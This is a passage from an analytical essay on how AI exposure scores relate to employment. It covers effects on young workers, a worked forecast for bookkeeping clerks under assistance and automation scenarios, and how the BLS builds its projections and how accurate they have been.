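Remote work is the alternative explanation with the most support. Employers may find beginners harder to train at a distance and so hire fewer of them. Occupations that can be done from home also tend to be exposed to AI. Dominski and colleagues cite an estimate that remote work explains about two thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. When they controlled for how common remote work was in each occupation, their own estimate for workers under 30 shrank by a third to a half and became less precise. The estimate hardly changed when they left out computer occupations.

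Recent graduates have received most of the public attention, but they may not be the worst affected. Dominski and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu that found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates through the summer. Dominski and colleagues' own estimate for young graduates is consistent with no effect or with one as large as that for young people without degrees.

### Narrower jobs at the start of a career

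Bundling is one possible explanation for why age matters. Dominski and colleagues suggest that experienced workers do a wider range of tasks than inexperienced workers, including some that still need human judgement. An occupation's exposure score averages over both groups.

Suppose a firm has ten clerks who each work 40 hours a week. Four juniors spend 30 of those hours entering invoices, and six seniors spend 10. If software can do all the invoice entry, it can do 180 of the 400 hours, so the occupation's exposure score is 45%. The seniors use the time they save to chase late payers and advise clients. The juniors have 40 hours of other work left between them, which is enough for one job, so the firm needs three fewer juniors. That is 30% of all the clerk jobs and 75% of the junior ones. The firm can make this reduction without dismissing anyone, by not replacing juniors who leave.

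This matches the main findings, in which employment falls among young workers, mostly through reduced hiring, and holds steady among older workers. It also fits a finding in the 2025 payroll study. In occupations with few graduates, exposed workers fell behind up to about age 40, perhaps because a customer service agent does much the same tasks at 35 as at 23. Dominski and colleagues also estimate a decline among workers aged 30 to 49 without a degree, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

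But none of these studies observed what individual workers do, and several other explanations would produce the same pattern. Employers who expect AI to reduce their need for staff would hire fewer beginners even if everyone in the occupation did identical work, because cutting recruitment is easier than dismissing people. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors emphasise the kind of knowledge an occupation relies on. They find that young workers' employment has fallen in occupations that rely on what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, whereas experienced workers' employment has grown where people learn mainly by practice. A junior's tasks could be as varied as a senior's and still depend more on textbook knowledge.

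Testing the bundling explanation would require data on the tasks and hours of junior and senior workers in the same firms, before and after those firms adopted AI. If the explanation is right, juniors with broad jobs should have fared better than juniors with narrow jobs in the same occupation. If interest rates caused the slowdown in hiring instead, there is no particular reason to expect this difference.

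### What the scores predict

Exposure scores predict where people use AI much better than they predict what happens to employment. Dominski and colleagues compared several scores with the share of workers in each of 141 occupations who reported using generative AI in a survey by Bick and colleagues. The correlation was 0.73 for the broadest score by Eloundou and colleagues and 0.71 for Dominski and colleagues' own measure of rising exposure, so each explains at least half of the variation in AI use between occupations. The increase in exposure from chatbots to reasoning models, taken alone, had a slightly higher correlation of 0.77.

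The rise in exposure and a dozen characteristics of each occupation's workforce together explain only 4% of the differences in employment growth between occupations, and 8% among workers under 30. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, since the Current Population Survey interviews few people in any one occupation. But the figures are low enough that a score is of little use for predicting what will happen to a particular occupation.

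Exposure scores are also a poor guide to whether an occupation will grow or shrink. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* found high exposure among both engineers, whose numbers the BLS expects to grow, and payroll clerks, whose numbers it expects to fall, much like the contrast between accountants and bookkeeping clerks. These are only projections, but actual employment shows a similar split. Dominski and colleagues cite data to early 2025 in which, among the most exposed quarter of occupations, some with many graduates, such as software development, grew, while some with few, such as customer service, shrank.

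Results for whole industries can even have the opposite sign. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that Johnston and Makridis, using US data through 2024, found that exposure was associated with rising employment in a sector, while Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer young workers. Both could be right if the industries grew by hiring experienced people.

Average pay is also easy to misread. Dominski and colleagues found that hourly earnings rose by about 2% more for each extra 12 points of exposure. When they compared workers with the same characteristics, the difference disappeared. The average had risen because exposed occupations now employ fewer young people and more graduates. Travel agents' average pay could have risen in the same way when the lowest-paid agents left.

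## How to turn an exposure score into a forecast

A forecaster needs six more inputs to turn an exposure score into a number of jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans offers six questions to ask about any occupation: which tasks are exposed, what expertise the remaining work needs, whether workers can use the time they save to do that work better, whether firms will redesign the job, how elastic demand is, and what the available data miss. The six inputs below cover most of these topics, and also include the time people spend checking the machine's work and the share of workers who use it, which his questions don't mention.

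- Time share: the part of the working week that the exposed tasks take up. A score that counts every task equally needs converting into hours first.
- Net time saved: the hours a worker saves on those tasks after instructing the software, checking its output and correcting its mistakes.
- Adoption: the share of workers in the occupation who will use the software by the date of the forecast.
- Separability: whether an employer can take the tasks out of the job altogether, or one person still has to do them with the machine's help.
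- Who can do the remaining tasks: pay tends to fall if more people qualify and to rise if fewer do.
- Demand: how much more customers buy as the price falls, and how much more they would have bought without AI.

The share of labour time that automation removes, s in the employment formula, is the time share multiplied by the net saving and by adoption. Separability affects the saving, and pay affects the price.

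Checking AI's work can take up much of the time it saves. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), BLS economists expect lawyers to keep reviewing AI's drafts in detail, because the drafts may contain errors or miss the legal context. They expect a stronger effect on paralegals, whose employment they projected to grow by 1.2% between 2023 and 2033, compared with 5.2% for lawyers.

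Actual use is also far below what the scores imply is possible. By the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found that work-related use of Claude covered only 33%. Authorising prescription refills for pharmacies, for example, is rated fully exposed, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. The 33% covers one company's AI and counts tasks, so a forecaster can't use it directly as the share of workers who have adopted AI.

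### A worked forecast

In this example, all bookkeeping clerks work for practices that sell bookkeeping to other firms. They spend 24 hours of a 40-hour week, or 60%, on exposed tasks. Labour is 60% of the practices' costs, wages stay the same, the software is free, and the practices pass on every saving to their clients.

In an assistance scenario, half of all clerks use AI, which halves the time that their exposed tasks take. For example, the software might do all of these tasks but leave the clerk with 12 hours a week of instructing and checking. Labour time then falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%, and the average price falls by 0.6 × 15% = 9%. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 11%, to 0.85 × 0.91^(−0.5) = 0.89 of its old level. With an elasticity of 2, it rises by 3%.

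In a takeover scenario, every practice hands the exposed tasks to software that needs no checking, so labour time falls by the full 60% and the price falls by 36%.

| Scenario | Labour time removed | Jobs if elasticity is 0 | Jobs if elasticity is 0.5 | Jobs if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance, half of clerks | 15% | −15% | −11% | +3% |
| Takeover, all clerks | 60% | −60% | −50% | −2% |

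Treating a 60% score as a forecast gives the −60% in the bottom row. That forecast is correct only if the software takes over every exposed task in every firm and clients buy no more bookkeeping than before.

### Which input matters most

Net time saved and adoption account for most of the gap between the simple reading and the assistance forecast, cutting the predicted loss from 60% to 15%. An elasticity of 0.5 reduces it only a little further, to 11%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore first find out how many hours the software saves and how many workers use it. In this calculation, the loss cannot exceed the share of labour time removed.

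The forecast depends more on the elasticity of demand as automation goes further. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changes the forecast by 14 percentage points in the assistance scenario and by 48 in the takeover scenario. Even with an elasticity of 2, employment peaks at a gain of about 4%, when automation has removed a third of labour time, and falls below its starting level once automation has removed more than 56%.

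The right scenario depends largely on whether the tasks can be separated. If a clerk needs to know what is in the invoices to deal with late payers, practices will probably keep using the software to assist the clerk, even when it could do more. The formula also treats jobs as divisible, so it understates the loss where a small firm has one clerk and too few hours remain to justify the post.

A change in pay can reverse the forecast. In the assistance scenario with an elasticity of 2, a 10% fall in wages, perhaps because more people can now do the work, increases the 3% gain to 15%, while a 10% rise in wages turns the 3% gain into an 8% loss. Using the saved time for better work has a smaller effect. If the clerks spend a third of it on more careful bookkeeping that clients don't pay extra for, the loss at an elasticity of 0.5 is 7% instead of 11%.

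All of these figures compare employment with what it would have been without AI, so the forecaster still has to add the growth that would have happened anyway. If growth in the number of firms raises demand for bookkeeping by 10%, the 11% loss becomes a fall of only 2% (0.89 × 1.10 = 0.98). In a BLS study of occupations at risk from automation, Handel criticises writers on the subject for usually leaving this growth out.

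Handel's figures on past declines are also a useful check on a forecast. Of the 669 US occupations he followed from 1999 to 2018, about 15% shrank by a quarter or more per decade, and these accounted for 9% of all jobs in 1999. Only 21 shrank by half or more per decade, and they accounted for 1% of jobs. A forecast of 50% fewer clerks within ten years would put a large occupation in that small group. It might be right, since this period predates generative AI, but it needs more support than a high exposure score.

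### How the BLS allows for AI

*AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* describes how the BLS projects employment, starting from the economy instead of from tasks. The bureau projects the size of the labour force, the growth of the economy, and what households, firms and governments will buy. It then works out how much each industry must produce and how many people that industry will employ. Finally, it uses a table of the occupations in each industry to convert those totals into numbers of clerks, nurses and so on.

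Analysts account for AI mainly in that last table, by raising or lowering an occupation's share of an industry's jobs. For the 2024–34 projections, the BLS lowered the share of claims adjusters because it expected software and AI to automate much of their work. It lowered the share of database administrators partly because other roles were absorbing their tasks, and raised the share of computer research scientists because it expected firms to want more AI. These changes reflect time saved, tasks moving between jobs, and demand, but the bureau judges the size of each effect instead of calculating it.

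Exposure scores play only a small part in BLS's employment projections. According to its *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, staff used Felten's scores, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to decide which occupations to study closely, then considered productivity, replacement and new demand for each one. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the bureau assumes technology will progress at its historical pace and generally adjusts its projections conservatively, where there is convincing evidence. The exposure categories it introduced in August 2026 are separate from the projections.

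Occupations with high exposure scores therefore often aren't projected to shrink. TechInformed reports that web developers and customer service representatives are among 206 occupations in the "very high" exposure category. The BLS expects web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4% between 2025 and 2035 and customer service representative jobs to fall by 5%. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows total employment growing by 3.5%, computer and mathematical occupations by 7.3%, and data scientists by 34.6%, while office and administrative support loses 752,100 jobs, or 4%.

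Employment projections for software developers show how quickly forecasts can change. O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists BLS growth projections of 17.9% for 2023–33 and 16% for 2024–34. BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives 10% for 2025–35. The bureau now expects 1,892,600 developers in 2035, fewer than the 1,961,400 it had expected a year earlier for 2034. It still expects growth because firms want more software for AI, connected devices and security.

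Anthropic compared its observed exposure measure with the BLS employment projections for 2024–34. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. By that estimate, employment of computer programmers, whose exposure is 75%, would grow 4.5 points less than employment in an occupation with no exposure. The 2023 ratings alone had no such correlation. Anthropic takes its result as some validation of its measure, but BLS staff had used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

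### How accurate BLS projections have been

The BLS is usually right about the direction of change, but this shows limited forecasting skill because most occupations grow. In its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024, the bureau found that it had correctly projected growth or decline for 19 of the 22 major occupational groups (86%). Predicting growth for every group would have been correct for 18. The bureau projected average growth of 6.5%, but the actual figure was 12.9%. It attributes the difference to the recoveries after the Great Recession and the pandemic.

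A harder test is whether the projections beat a simple model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. When the BLS made this comparison for detailed occupations, the errors in the projected shares added up to 19.6 for its projections and 21.1 for the simple model, a 7% improvement. The BLS projections were more accurate for 475 occupations and less accurate for 345. In the BLS evaluation for 2012 to 2022, the improvement was only 4%.

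Results over longer periods are similar. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that the bureau had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. Massenkoff examined 80 years of the bureau's occupational outlooks, according to Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025). Occupations with strong forecasts grew more, but the forecasts were not much better than extrapolating the previous decade. Massenkoff infers that jobs usually disappear over decades, not years. The bureau has also overestimated technology's effect on jobs, as when it wrote in 1963 that supersonic airliners would slow the growth in the number of pilots.

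Average accuracy matters less to someone who wants to know about a particular occupation. The table combines Handel's figures for 2008–18, data on photographic workers from *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, and data on secretaries from BLS's *Evaluating 1988–2000 employment projections* (2004).

| Occupation | Period | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, except legal and medical | 1988–2000 | +385,000 jobs | −59,000 jobs |
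| Photographic process workers | 2004–14 | −23.6% | −66.6% |
| Computer programmers | 2008–18 | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | 2008–18 | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Customer service representatives | 2008–18 | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Labourers and freight movers | 2008–18 | −0.8% | +27.5% |

Some of the largest errors cancel out in the totals. Handel's 27 occupations, which writers on automation had named as vulnerable, together grew by 7.5%, compared with a projected 7.8%. But when an occupation collapsed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tended to expect a much smaller decline. It anticipated digital cameras and lowered its projection for photographic workers before their numbers began to fall, but it still predicted only about a third of the loss.

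Some forecasts miss because tasks move from one job to another. Better office technology made secretaries more productive, but managers also took over some of their routine work. The BLS notes that other computer occupations increasingly do the work of programmers, so part of the 41% fall may reflect programming that continued under other job titles. A forecast that assumes each job keeps the same tasks would miss both changes.

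The bureau has also been right to be cautious. In the 2010s it did not adjust its projections for self-driving trucks, because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay them. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

### If firms reorganise all at once

The most serious objection to the BLS method is that it could miss sudden change. Where tasks are complementary, firms may automate nothing for years and then several tasks at once, so past trends would give no warning. BLS staff acknowledge that their methods are not designed for extremely rapid technological change and that AI could progress faster than in the past.

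One reply is that national employment can change gradually even if each employer changes abruptly, as when AT&T converted one city after another to dial telephones over several decades. This reply is weaker for AI, because a better model can reach thousands of firms in the same week, and many could cross the threshold together. They would still have to reorganise their work, rewrite contracts and satisfy regulators, which should spread the job losses over some years.

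Employment data to May 2025 don't show a general break. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% over the year, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service is more worrying. The number of representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in that one year, according to the Daily Herald, while the BLS projects a loss of 141,800 over the decade to 2035.

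The two figures are compatible because the decade starts after most of that fall. But for the projection to be right, the decline must slow to an average of about 0.5% a year, roughly a tenth of its recent pace. The BLS doesn't project the years between 2025 and 2035, so a steep early fall wouldn't show that the projection was wrong until much later.

A forecaster can allow for a threshold by reporting both scenarios with a probability for each. Suppose the chance of takeover is one in five and the demand elasticity is 0.5. The forecast job loss for the clerks is then 11% without takeover and 50% with it. The weighted average is 19%, which matches neither scenario. An agency planning retraining needs to prepare for the 11% loss and know what the first sign of the 50% loss would be.

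### Data that would give early warning

Official counts of jobs by occupation would show a sudden change late. The BLS survey of employers pools three years of responses, and *Execution and Evaluation* points out that this smooths year-to-year changes. If the survey were a simple three-year average, a sudden 30% fall would appear as 10% in the first year and 20% in the second. The bureau's model is more complicated, but it causes a similar kind of delay. The survey also samples each workplace at most once in three years, so it can't follow a firm through a reorganisation.

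The most direct warning of a move from assistance to takeover would come from records of how workers spend their time before and after their employer adopts AI. Gans recommends collecting these along with measures of the quality of the remaining work. In the worked example, clerks whose exposed tasks shrink from 24 hours a week to 12 are getting assistance. If those hours then drop to nearly zero at several practices within a few months, those practices have moved to takeover, though the exposure score would be 60% throughout.

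Job advertisements could reveal a reorganisation before headcounts change. Gans suggests looking for vacancies in new specialist roles. A bookkeeping practice that advertises for one person to review software output for 200 clients has probably decided to take those tasks out of its clerks' jobs. Vacancies in existing occupations are also informative. The Daily Herald reports that economists at Goldman Sachs found openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI is likely to substitute for workers. They also found that openings had fallen more gradually where AI is likely to assist workers or has little effect. Advertisements would not show cases where employers give new work to people with old job titles.

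Hiring by age is the warning sign with the most data so far. Anthropic used the monthly household survey to track the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the most exposed occupations. Since ChatGPT's release, that rate has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, relative to unexposed occupations, with no similar fall among older workers. The result is barely statistically significant, and some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to college. Unemployment is a less sensitive signal. Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a rise of about one percentage point among exposed workers relative to others, so it would detect a doubling from 3% to 6% but probably miss a slow reduction in hiring.

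Payroll records can miss changes in the work itself. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI to save time on documentation and support tickets, then spends that time improving a tool they enjoy working on. Their pay and paid hours stay the same. He therefore recommends asking workers about their wellbeing and how intense their work is.

Exposure scores can be used to help choose which occupations to monitor this closely, since collecting time records for every job would be expensive. California's Employment Development Department says it is working to combine the state's employment data with exposure measures for this purpose. To detect a reorganisation early, the department would also need to know which tasks employers have stopped giving their clerks.
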